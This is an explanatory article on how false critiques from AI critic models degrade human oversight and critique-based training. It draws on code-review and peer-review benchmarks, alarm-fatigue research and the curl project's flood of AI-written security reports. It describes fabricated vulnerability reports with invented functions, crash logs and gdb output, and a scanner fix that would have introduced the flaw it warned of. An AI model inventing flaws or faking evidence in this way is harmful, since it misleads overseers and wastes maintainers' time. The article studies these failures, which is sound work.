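# How false critiques degrade human oversight and critique-based training

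## What a false critique is and whom it can harm

An AI critic is a model that reports faults in a piece of work, such as computer code, an answer to a question, a scientific paper or another model's output. Critics have spread because models now write faster than people can check. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites records from more than 10,000 software developers, in which review time per proposed change rose 91% in teams that used AI heavily. Many teams now have a second model review each change before a person does.

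A false critique reports a fault that the work does not have. Critics make this mistake as well as missing real faults. A false critique can do harm even when the work is sound, because people and models act on critiques, and acting on a false one can waste hours or ruin a correct answer.

### A correct function and an invented bug

Suppose a programmer asks a model for a Python function that returns the largest number in a non-empty list. The model's function takes the first number as the largest so far, then steps through the positions in `range(1, len(numbers))` and swaps in any bigger number. This is correct because Python counts positions from zero and `range` leaves out its end value, so the loop ends on the last number. A second model reviews the function, reports that the loop skips the last number, and proposes adding one to the end value. With that change, the function tries to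 read past the end of the list and crashes every time.

The model that wrote the function is the worker model. The model that reviewed it is the critic, or reviewer, though a person can also fill this role. The programmer, who decides what to do about the critic's report, is the overseer. An AI company might also pay a person, called a rater, to judge the function, and use that judgment as training data.

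If the critic had said that Python's built-in `max` does the same job in one line, it would have been right, but the programmer would have had little reason to change the code. A critique that is true but too minor to act on is a nitpick. The distinction between a nitpick and a false critique is less clear when a critic rejects work because of a nitpick, since the remark is true but the verdict is wrong.

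False critiques from real models look much like the invented one. In one example from *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), a model misapplied a rule about how many bits a value takes up and so rejected a correct description of a computer circuit. Other rejections in the same tests relied on requirements that were not in the specification. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) sorted 4,190 explanations that five older models gave for rejecting correct Python code. In nearly half, the models claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an example of an input that would fail. They invented a requirement in another 14%, alleged a boundary mistake like the one above in 13%, and misread the task in 12%. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so pedantry explains little of the problem.

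A model used to check critiques can miss most of the false ones. *CRJudgeBench* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if the technical claims in review comments on real Python projects were right, given the code. The best general-purpose model in the test, GLM-5.3, accepted 99% of the sound comments but recognised only 21% of the false ones. Most of the false comments were made by altering true ones, for instance by changing "not used" to "used", so the 21% figure may not apply to mistakes that critics make unprompted.

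### Why most flags can be false

Three rates describe a critic, and they are easy to mix up:

- Recall is the share of flawed pieces of work that the critic flags.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of sound pieces of work that the critic flags.
- Precision is the share of the critic's flags that are correct.

The false-alarm rate is the share of sound work that a critic flags, while one minus precision is the share of its flags that are false. Because sound work usually far outnumbers flawed work, a critic can have a low false-alarm rate even when most of its flags are false.

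If a critic with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% reviews 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are flawed, it flags 40 of the flawed outputs and 95 of the 950 sound ones. Only 40 of its 135 flags are correct, a precision of 30%. If the worker model improves until only 10 outputs in 1,000 are flawed, the same critic produces 8 true flags and 99 false ones, and its precision drops to 7%.

| Flawed outputs per 1,000 | True flags | False flags | Precision |
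|---|---|---|---|
| 167 | 134 | 83 | 62% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

The share of flawed work in the top row comes from a measurement by Shen and colleagues. They examined AI agents' code changes to Django, a widely used web framework, that had passed a benchmark's tests, and found that 16.7% of those changes failed a stricter set of tests.

In general, if *p* is the share of work that is flawed, *r* the recall and *a* the false-alarm rate, then

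precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *a*(1 − *p*)).

The same relation is easier to use as odds. The odds that a flag is correct equal (*r*/*a*) × *p*/(1 − *p*). For the critic above, *r*/*a* is 8, so most of its flags are false whenever fewer than one output in nine is flawed. For half its flags to be correct when 1% of outputs are flawed, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.8%.

The work improves from row to row of the table while the critic stays equally good. The calculation probably overstates the critic's performance slightly, because it holds recall fixed as the worker model gets better, and the flaws that remain in good work may well be harder to see. Mahmud offers some support for this. On the same circuit designs, reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs written by models but only 9 of 504 simple bugs inserted by changing a single operator.

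Current models can fall near the middle of this table. Shen and colleagues had three Claude models review 90 Django changes at three levels of effort, for a total of 810 reviews. The models rejected wrong changes in 205 of 495 reviews (41%) and correct changes in 27 of 315 (9%). If 16.7% of incoming changes are wrong, those rates imply that about half of all rejections would be mistaken. The labels are disputable, however, because for 32 of the 55 changes labeled wrong, the failing test may check something that was not in the original request.

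### The threshold between misses and false alarms

Every critic has a threshold, stated or not, for how strong a suspicion must be before the critic reports it. A critic with a lower threshold catches more flaws but also flags more sound work. A critic that flags everything has 100% recall but is useless, because its flags don't distinguish flawed work from sound work.

For this reason, recall means little on its own. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best system caught 71. The study did not measure false positives, so we can't tell whether that system was good at distinguishing errors from sound work or just flagged a lot of passages.

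In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) measured how often models flagged flawed programs and how often they flagged correct ones. The flawed programs were hard cases that had already passed a first set of tests. A model read short programs up to eight times, and Dong counted a program as flagged if any one reading blocked it. Recall, the share of flawed programs flagged, rose from 10.7% with one reading to 30.0% with eight, at which point the model had also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs. Pooling twenty readings from three families of models raised recall to 48.2% and flags on correct programs to 36.0%. Dong concludes that "a recall number is an operating point", meaning that it reflects one particular trade-off between catching flawed programs and flagging correct ones.

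The wording of a request can also change the threshold. On one benchmark, when Jin and Chen asked GPT-4o only whether each program met its requirement, it accepted 19 buggy programs and rejected 184 correct ones. When they also asked for an explanation and a fix, it accepted almost no buggy programs but rejected 451 correct ones.

Some changes improve on this trade-off. When Mahmud had reviewers write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, mostly because it rejected fewer correct designs. Asking for careful reasoning after the verdict did not help. Jin and Chen's longer prompts put the verdict first, which may be part of why explanations made the results worse in their experiment.

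### How common false critiques are in 2026

Mahmud's tests give a false-alarm rate in the strict sense, the fraction of sound items wrongly rejected. Twelve models each reviewed 114 correct circuit designs and 114 buggy ones. They rejected between 1.8% (Claude Haiku 5.5) and 58.8% (GPT-4.1, an older model) of the correct designs. Eleven of the twelve missed at most 3.5% of the bugs. In total, the models rejected correct designs 325 times and missed bugs 59 times, so false critiques were by far the more common error on this task.

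Scientific papers are a harder case, because no test suite can certify that a paper is sound. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet et al., 2026) tested up to twelve AI reviewers on 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 on machine learning. The reviewers were run on four copies of each paper, three with planted errors and one clean. An AI model then picked out the definite claims of error in each review of a clean copy. Panels of models from different companies, with access to the papers, judged the claims about citations and general issues, while software checked those about arithmetic and mathematics. Each claim was classed as a confirmed issue, a false positive or ambiguous.

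The team's false-positive rate is the share of those flags that were clearly false. Excluding two small specialised models that did badly throughout, every reviewer had a rate below 9% on the astrophysics papers, and six of nine had a rate below 10% on the machine learning papers. The other three, all single models working from a very long prompt, ranged from 11.5% to 22.7%. Flags about mathematics were far less reliable. Among the leading systems, 30% of mathematical flags were false on astrophysics papers and 67% on machine learning papers, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. Mathematics accounted for half of all the false flags.

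These percentages are a poor guide to how many sound papers attract a false critique. Given a one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 raised 131 flags on the 15 clean machine-learning papers, and 12 of those flags were false. That is 9% of the flags, but they could affect as many as 12 of the 15 papers. A "clean" copy was the paper as its authors had posted it, so a flag on it could be correct.

A short checklist prompt raised Claude Opus 4.7's detection of planted errors in astrophysics from 37% to 53%, but it also raised the share of its flags that were false from 1% to 19%. A very long prompt reached the same detection rate, and 5% of its flags were false.

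The low overall figures are uncertain. The judges on the general-issues panel agreed only weakly (pairwise correlations of 0.32 to 0.58), and no person checked their verdicts. Zubeldia and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the difficulty of telling a real but minor issue from a spurious one, so the measurement is weakest for nitpicks. The mathematics verdicts came from a component of Skepthical, a reviewer that the same team built and entered in the comparison.

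Errors in the reference labels can also inflate the count of false critiques. In one of Dong's tests, a model flagged 12 of 74 research results that were supposed to be faultless, but closer reading showed that 8 of the flags pointed to real defects Dong had introduced by accident. Shen and colleagues changed 11 of their 90 labels after rechecking them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) built the *FindTheFlaws* collection of test problems partly for this reason, and had experts confirm the correct solutions as well as mark the errors in the flawed ones.

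### Three routes to harm

An overseer who has investigated many false flags may ignore the next one even when it is correct. Alarm researchers would call this a loss of compliance (acting when an alarm sounds), which they distinguish from reliance (trusting that all is well when the alarm is silent).

People may also believe the critic. The programmer in the example then applies the fix and breaks the function, or a rater marks a good answer down.

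Models can act on false critiques as well. A worker model that revises its output in response to one may make a correct answer wrong, and a model that learns from critiques may start to hedge or to avoid whatever gets criticized.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training language models to behave as people want, can spread a rater's mistake. Raters typically see two outputs for the same request and choose the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, which scores outputs. Training adjusts the scores until the gap between them predicts the raters' choices. In the usual formula, the probability that raters prefer output A to output B is 1/(1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B)), where *s* is the score. The worker model then writes many new outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. No person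 looks at most of these outputs. Some developers show raters a critic's comments because raters overlook things, and Recchia and colleagues describe an early experiment in which such comments helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries. But if false comments lead raters to reject a sound way of solving a problem often enough, the reward model will learn to give it a low score wherever it appears.

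A critique-and-revise loop can run without a rater. The worker model writes a draft, the critic comments on it, and the worker model revises it using the comments. This repeats until the critic accepts the draft or the loop reaches a limit on rounds. In Self-Refine, one model is both worker and critic. CrossAudit, the system Dong tested, instead requires a critic from a different company and allows three rounds of revision by default. It also blocks edits outside the part of the work under review and alerts the critic when a revision removes a check from the code. A draft that is already right can't become more correct, so revising improves overall correctness only if the loop repairs more wrong answers than it damages right ones. Developers sometimes then train the worker model to imitate the revised versions, including any answers that the loop changed from right to wrong.

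## Hospital and air-traffic alarms: when people stop responding

Researchers studied how people respond to false alarms decades before AI critics existed. They did much of this work in laboratories, where the experimenter controls how often the alarm is right, but some studied air traffic controllers and doctors at work. Like a critique, an alarm requires a person to decide whether to act on it, but it comes without reasons.

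### The cry-wolf effect

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz ran some of the early experiments on false alarms and described them in the book *Cry Wolf* (1984). Participants watched a clock as they waited for a strong electric shock due at a set time, but the shock never came. Breznitz measured their fear by heart rate and skin conductance. After a cancelled threat, participants reacted less to the next one, a loss of credibility known as the cry-wolf effect.

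The effect was larger when the cancelled threat had seemed more probable and when the new threat resembled it. Explaining afterwards why the first threat had been cancelled did not restore the credibility of the next threat.

Fear is only an indirect measure of action, though. In some of the experiments, participants could also protect themselves from the shock, and they received three successive warnings over the three minutes before it was due. Most of those who acted did so as soon as the first warning began.

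### Matching the response rate to the alarm

*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports an experiment from Bliss's doctoral work, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (1993). Alarms interrupted 138 students while they worked on other tasks, and either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% or so responded to all of the alarms or to none. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates only modestly.

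Matching, or responding to the same share of alarms as are true, is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true and a person responds to a random 75% of them, they decide correctly 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. Responding to every alarm would be right 75% of the time. When only 25% of alarms are true, matching is still right 62.5% of the time, and ignoring every alarm is right 75% of the time.

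Counting right decisions also treats both mistakes as equally bad, which they seldom are. Suppose that ignoring a true alarm costs *M* and responding to a false one costs *F*. If a share *p* of alarms are true (the alarm's precision), a person who cannot check should respond whenever

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed fire is 99 times as harmful as a needless evacuation, people should leave the building even when only 2% of alarms are real. Someone who responded to just 2% of alarms, to match the share that are real, would stay inside for 98% of the real fires.

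Later work complicates the view of people as matchers. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant, doing mental arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system judged the quality of each container of product. The alarm caught 80% of bad containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The experimenters kept these rates fixed and varied only how common bad containers were, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true, depending on the group.

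By the second block of trials, students responded to about 16% of alarms in the group where 10% were true, and to nearly all of them in the groups where 70% or 90% were true. In the three groups where half or fewer of the alarms were true, most students did not match their response rate to the share of true alarms, although the group averages looked like probability matching. Of the 35 students in these groups, 16 ignored almost every alarm, 3 responded to almost every one, and 16 fell in between. Those in between usually responded more often than matching would predict.

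The pay scheme probably encouraged all-or-nothing behavior. Students earned two points for a right decision about a container and lost two for a wrong one, so it made sense to ignore an alarm that was usually false. Ignoring the alarms also left more time for the arithmetic, and students in the low-precision groups did somewhat better at it.

In this experiment, an equally good alarm lost most of its influence when faults became rare. Overseers may likewise stop listening to an AI critic as worker models improve and make fewer errors, even if the critic has not become any worse.

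Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 participants in total. In the first, students had no way to check whether an alarm was true. In the second, they could check it against other data, and the cry-wolf effect was much smaller. The effect stayed small in the third experiment, which made checking more laborious. But the fourth added another task, and the extra workload changed how people responded.

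### Compliance and reliance

An alarm system can influence people both when it sounds and when it is silent. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler call the first effect compliance and the second reliance. A driver complies with a collision warning by braking when it sounds, and relies on it by no longer watching the road because it is silent.

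In theory, false alarms should damage only compliance. Whether to act on an alarm depends on the share of alarms that are true. Whether to trust silence depends on a different quantity, the share of silences that are correct:

correct silences / (correct silences + missed faults).

If a system never misses a fault, there is no fault when the alarm is silent, however many false alarms it gives. A rational operator would double-check every alarm from such a system and ignore the equipment the rest of the time. An operator whose alarm often misses faults should instead keep watching the equipment but act at once when the alarm sounds.

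In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. To tell whether the system had failed, they had to work out the gauge's current value and compare it with a permitted range that changed every 30 seconds. They did 20 practice trials and then 80 that counted, and the system failed in half of those 80.

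One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 normal trials. A fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of mistake to expect, and after each trial the screen flashed green or red to show whether they were right.

| Alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Seconds to report a failure | Sensitivity (*d′*) |
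|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.82 | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.91 | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.88 | 2.61 |

Sensitivity measures how well the students, with or without an alarm, told failures from normal operation. It is calculated from their own recall and false-alarm rate, and higher is better. The students with the false-alarm-prone system were slower and less accurate than those with no alarm, even though their alarm caught every failure. The students whose alarm missed 80% of failures did about as well as the unaided group, because they kept watching the gauge and caught almost all the failures themselves.

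Students who received false alarms still reported a failure on 93% of true alarms, but they took 1.69 seconds to do so, compared with 0.41 seconds in the group with the perfect alarm. Dixon and colleagues infer that the students checked the gauge before responding. The checks were imperfect, since the students also reported a failure on 35% of the false alarms.

False alarms also damaged reliance, contrary to the theory. The researchers measured joystick errors in the first seconds of each trial, before any failure or alarm. The average error score was 243 in the group with false alarms, 182 in the group with misses, and roughly 100 to 130 in the other two groups. The difference between 243 and 182 could be due to chance. But the group with false alarms tracked the target much worse than the group with the perfect alarm, even though its members had no reason to watch the gauge while the alarm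 was silent.

It isn't clear why. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more than misses, so they come to see the whole system as error-prone and distrust its silences as well as its alarms. Frequent alarms may also be distracting, and this group heard 72 while the group with misses heard 8. Or the students may have been glancing at the gauge early to be ready for the next alarm. That would have been reasonable because an alarm sounded on nine trials out of ten, and it would make them seem to rely less on the system even if they didn't distrust its silences. The researchers doubt this explanation because the group responded slowly when alarms sounded.

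The study had only about eight students per group, too few to settle how much worse false alarms are than misses in general. Other experiments have given conflicting results on whether compliance and reliance are separate, and Manzey and colleagues cite findings on both sides.

### Air traffic controllers who had already acted

Laboratory studies may overstate the danger of false alarms in air traffic control. Controllers receive a conflict alert when software projects that two aircraft will soon come closer than the rules allow, and a minimum safe altitude warning when an aircraft is too low. After several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked its researchers to study what happens to these alerts. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) examined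 radar data and voice recordings for 607 conflict alerts and 178 altitude warnings.

Controllers handling aircraft between airports did not respond to 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of altitude warnings, compared with 44% and 61% for controllers handling aircraft near airports. None of the unanswered alerts led to an operational error, the FAA's term for a failure to keep aircraft safely separated. When controllers did respond to a conflict, they had acted before the alert 67% of the time. About a third of conflict alerts were so brief that the controller must have already dealt with the problem or it must have resolved on its own.

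Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were nuisances, meaning valid by the software's rules but giving the controller no useful information. Adding the unanswered alerts to those that controllers had anticipated gives that range. The estimate therefore assumes that controllers were right not to respond, so it can't be used as evidence that they were. In a later paper, *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (2008), the same researchers simply called the unanswered shares "unnecessary".

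The absence of operational errors is better evidence that the dismissals were correct, but the sample contained only about 300 unanswered conflict alerts. Finding no errors in that many cases is statistically compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1%, which would be worryingly high for air traffic control.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for the cry-wolf effect, in which false alerts teach controllers to ignore true ones. They studied radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five facilities and classed 47% of the alerts as false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or late responses to true alerts, nor more losses of separation. Five facilities are few for this comparison, and differences between them may hide an effect, but the result is evidence against a strong cry-wolf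 effect.

The controllers' situation differed from the students' in two ways that probably matter. First, controllers can check an alert by looking at the radar display, which they already watch as the main part of their job. The gauge in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues took mental effort to read, and in Manzey's first experiment there was nothing to check. Second, controllers often saw the conflict before the software flagged it. Wickens and colleagues also found this anticipation and considered it desirable. A controller who has already turned one of the aircraft loses nothing by ignoring the alert.

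Good independent information matters even more when nearly every alert is false. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts recorded over 11 months in West Africa's upper airspace and found that 313 were false. By the formula above, a controller with no way to check the alerts should still respond if a missed conflict is more than about 157 times as bad as a needless response, and most people would think it is. In practice, these controllers had other tools for anticipating conflicts, including one that compares flight plans.

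People also have to notice that alarms are false before they can lose trust in them. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) studied tornado warnings in the southeastern United States. The share of false warnings in a county did not predict whether residents took protective action. It also did not correlate with residents' estimates of that share, and residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. The laboratory students, by contrast, knew from the start or soon learned how unreliable their alarms were.

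### Doctors who override alerts

Prescribing software in hospitals and clinics interrupts doctors with warnings, for instance about an allergy or a dangerous drug combination. The doctor can usually override the alert. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts et al., 2006) reviewed the research and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

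An override can be a correct decision, although such figures are often cited as evidence of alert fatigue. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) found that prescribers overrode 52.6% of 157,483 alerts. The researchers judged about 53% of the overrides appropriate, so nearly half may have been mistakes.

Doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about patients with poor kidney function, but 92% of the allergy overrides were appropriate, compared with only 12% of the kidney overrides. So doctors dismissed mostly useful alerts about as often as mostly useless ones. This fits Dixon and colleagues' suggestion that people judge an alert system as a whole, though doctors may also have had separate reasons for dismissing each type.

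Repetition also seems to make people less likely to respond. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analyzed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. About a third of the reminders they received, such as prompts to order a test, were repeats for the same patient in the same year. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder in a visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share that were repeats.

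A repeated reminder may be true, so its harm is closer to that of nitpicks than to that of false critiques. Ancker and colleagues did not judge whether each refusal was right, and some clinicians had presumably already considered the advice. Acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not steadily decline over time, and the number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. This pattern fits overload from too many uninformative messages at once better than it fits clinicians gradually tiring of alerts.

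### From alarms to written critiques

Unlike an alarm, a written critique comes with reasons, which often make it easy to check. The programmer in the earlier example, whose critic claimed that a loop skipped the last number, could run the function on a list whose last number is the largest and see within seconds that it returns the right answer. Overseers who can check critiques this easily are like the air traffic controllers, and false critiques may take up some of their time without leading them to ignore true ones.

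Other critiques are much harder to check. A reader may have to rework a proof to settle whether one step is valid. Manzey's fourth experiment suggests that workload matters too, and many teams adopt AI critics because their people have too much to review. An overseer with forty comments to get through may resort to guessing from the critic's record, as the students who had no way to check had to do. The section on code review comments covers how often developers act on them.

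Explanations can also persuade people of things that aren't true. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students reported a failure on 35% of false alarms, although the alarm was only a synthesized voice saying "one" and the gauge was in front of them. A false critique may name a line of code and fluently explain what goes wrong there. That explanation is not independent evidence, because it comes from the critic that flagged the line. Rereading it can make an overseer more confident even though the critique is no more likely to be correct. The overseer has to check the work itself, as the controllers checked the radar.

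People usually get worse feedback on critiques than participants got in the laboratory. A developer who accepts an invented bug sees no red screen, and may never find out about the mistake if the needless fix does no visible damage. In that case the developer still trusts the critic, and the harm comes from believing false critiques rather than from losing trust. Overseers who discover false critiques are the ones likely to grow wary.

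Authors' wariness could easily spread to the more reliable comments. The AI reviewers that Zubeldia and colleagues tested were far less reliable about mathematics than about general issues. An author who wastes an afternoon on two algebra mistakes that the AI invented might reasonably ignore its next algebra comment. But if the author behaves like the doctors who overrode allergy and kidney alerts at the same rate, the author will stop reading the comments on general issues too.

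Lost reliance would cause a different problem. A team that uses a critic to decide which changes need a person's attention saves time only if people can leave the unflagged changes alone. If false critiques also make people doubt that unflagged changes are safe to skip, they will go back to reading everything, and they will have the critic's comments to read as well.

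## The curl bug bounty and the flood of invented security flaws

curl is a free program and software library that transfers data over the internet. In *The pressure* (2026), its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has 30 billion installations, in everything from phones and cars to kitchen equipment. Seven people assess the security reports that strangers send in, and in 2025 Stenberg was the only one of them working on curl full-time. These seven are the overseers in this case. Their critics are the people who send reports, many of whom now pass on what a model wrote. Stenberg regularly publishes figures on the reports, so outsiders can see much of what the false ones cost.

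### A bounty that worked until 2025

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find security flaws. curl opened one in April 2019 on HackerOne, a website that handles security reports, and offered up to $2,000 per flaw (Stenberg, 2019, *the curl hackerone bug bounty*). The program went well for years. Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, counted 87 confirmed flaws and more than $100,000 in rewards. In the earlier years, over 15% of reports described a real vulnerability, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did.

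Stenberg mostly blames AI. In a May 2025 post that Willison (2025) reproduced, Stenberg said he would instantly ban anyone who sent "AI slop", meaning worthless machine-written reports. He added that curl had yet to receive a valid security report made with AI help. In *Death by a thousand slops*, published two months later, Stenberg (2025) estimated that slop made up about 20% of the year's submissions. In his slides for a February 2026 talk, *Open Source Security in spite of AI*, he gave a range of 30% to 70% and conceded that the exact rate is hard to assess.

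Obvious slop can't explain the whole fall. If a fifth of all reports were slop, removing them would have raised the confirmed share only from 5% to about 6%. Stenberg suspects that AI had also misled many people whose reports looked human-written, and that earlier researchers had already found the easy flaws. Growth in the number of reports probably explains most of the fall. Stenberg's later comparisons imply that curl received 2 to 2.5 times as many reports in 2025 as in 2024. If the number of real flaws among them had stayed the same, that growth alone would have cut a 15% confirmed share to between 6% and 7.5%.

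### Taking an invented report apart

Stenberg keeps a public list of slop reports. One of them, preserved as BugBoard's *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*, describes an alleged attack on HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. The attack supposedly makes data transfers depend on one another in a circle, which sends the program into runaway recursion and corrupts its memory.

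The report looks professional. It includes a command for gdb, a tool for examining crashed programs, and the supposed result, which shows an overwritten return address and the name of the function where the recursion happened. It even includes a rule for detecting the attack on a network.

But HTTP/3 has no stream dependencies. In HTTP/2, a client could declare that one transfer depended on another. In HTTP/3, clients instead give each transfer a level of urgency, so a circular dependency can't form. The function's name is also suspicious. It begins with "ngtcp2_http3", but ngtcp2 implements the transport layer underneath HTTP/3, and a companion library implements HTTP/3 itself.

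In his slides, Stenberg examines a similar example. The function, the crash, the gdb session and the register contents (the processor's values at the time of the supposed crash) were all made up.

Producing such a report takes a prompt or two. To refute it, a maintainer can start by searching for the function, which is quick. But a missing function doesn't prove the report false, because the reporter may have misspelled the name or may be using another version of curl or of a library it depends on. So the maintainer may have to build curl with HTTP/3 support, set up a hostile server and try the attack. A crash can prove that the flaw exists, but if nothing crashes the flaw could still be real, because memory errors often show up on one system and not on another. To be confident that the report is false, someone has to know the code and the protocol well enough to see that the attack can't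 work.

Asking the reporter for details often makes things worse by giving the team more text to check. Stenberg describes reporters who copy the questions into a model and paste back its answers, which are long and apologetic and may switch to a different claim.

Reviewing the findings of an AI scan can cost far more than running it. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes of an engineer's time per finding, the review would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. The 30 minutes is an assumption, but even at one minute per finding, the review would cost over ten times as much as the scan.

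### Hours of work per confirmed flaw

In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg estimates that each report occupied three or four team members for 30 minutes to three hours apiece, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. If a report takes *h* hours of work and a share *p* of reports are confirmed, the team spends *h*/*p* hours assessing reports for each confirmed flaw.

| Work per report | Hours per confirmed flaw at 15% | Hours per confirmed flaw at 5% |
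|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours (three people, 30 minutes each) | 10 | 30 |
| 3.5 hours (three or four people, one hour each) | 23 | 70 |
| 12 hours (four people, three hours each) | 80 | 240 |

The bottom row is probably too pessimistic about crude fakes. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), Stenberg writes that the team dismissed most reports quickly, although assessment could take from hours to several days.

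Some weeks were much worse than the average. In his weekly email of 20 December 2025, Stenberg mentioned twelve HackerOne reports in seven days, none of them confirmed. At 3.5 hours each, they would have taken 42 hours, or six hours per team member. He had earlier said that some of his colleagues might have only three hours a week for curl.

By the rule given for alarms, the team was still right to read every report. When 5% of reports are true, responding makes sense if missing a real flaw is more than 19 times as bad as wasting time on a false report. For software with 30 billion installations, it surely is. But the rule applies to one alarm at a time and holds only if someone is free to respond. The curl team was running out of hours, so it tried to reduce the number of reports by ending the bounty on 31 January 2026. It hoped this would remove the incentive for what Stenberg called "terror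 reporting".

### Better reports, and more of them

The number of reports dropped after the bounty payments stopped. The project had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, found GitHub's tools inadequate, and returned to HackerOne in March without rewards. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem in the reports after that return, even though people now used AI for almost every report. The share of reports that were confirmed was back to about 15% or 16%. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend.

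Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 18 April 2026 that reports were arriving at a rate of one every 20 hours, or about eight a week. If 15% were confirmed, that would be more than one real flaw a week. In mid-2025, with two reports a week and 5% confirmed, the team could expect one real flaw every ten weeks.

The team's attitude improved as the reports became more accurate. In January, Stenberg was still promising to ban and publicly ridicule people who sent slop. By the autumn, he objected to calling AI-assisted reports "slop" because they were typically correct, and he rejected calls to ignore them. Explanations did not restore lost credibility in Breznitz's experiments, but a few months of mostly accurate reports seem to have restored it at curl.

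It probably helped that the maintainers had judged each source of AI findings by its own record, unlike the doctors who overrode useful and useless alerts at similar rates. In the autumn of 2025, while banning people for slop, they worked through 809 possible problems that skilled researchers had found with two AI analyzers, ZeroPath and Aisle. According to Stenberg's weekly email of 17 October 2025, about 15% were real, and the team fixed them. The maintainers therefore read nearly 700 findings that led to no fix.

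The reports became more accurate, but the maintainers did not get their time back. Good reports take longer to assess than bad ones, and each confirmed flaw also needs a patch and a public advisory. By May 2026 the team was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg was spending almost all his days on them, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours. The maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July so that they could rest, as Stenberg recounts in his post *What the bliss taught us* (2026).

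### Real bugs that are not security flaws

Many of the new reports describe real bugs but mistake them for security flaws. In his October 2026 slides, Stenberg calls AI great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding security context. For example, a model may find that curl misbehaves under a strange combination of options that no real application would use. Such reports, which the team labels "just a bug", averaged about 43% of all vulnerability reports in the first ten months of 2026.

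If the confirmed share stayed near 15%, roughly two reports in five were neither a vulnerability nor a new bug. Some of those would be duplicates, which are now common because several people run the same tools on the same code. So even with the slop gone, many reports may still not be useful.

One batch from November gives a more detailed picture. Anthropic runs a service called OSS Scanner, which uses AI to look for vulnerabilities in important open-source projects, and curl had asked to join. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes an automated email announcing 45 vulnerabilities. The maintainers' verdicts were:

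| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Just a bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner's precision was 11% if a correct flag has to identify a vulnerability, but 91% if it only has to identify a real problem. Most of the 45 flags were therefore exaggerations of real faults, not false critiques in the strict sense. The team still had to assess each one fully to determine whether users were in danger. The 11% is also not quite comparable with earlier shares, because the project had recently become stricter about what counts as a minor vulnerability.

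The finding that was completely wrong recommended replacing curl's correct code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. A maintainer who trusted the scanner because of its other 44 findings might have followed the recommendation and made curl less safe.

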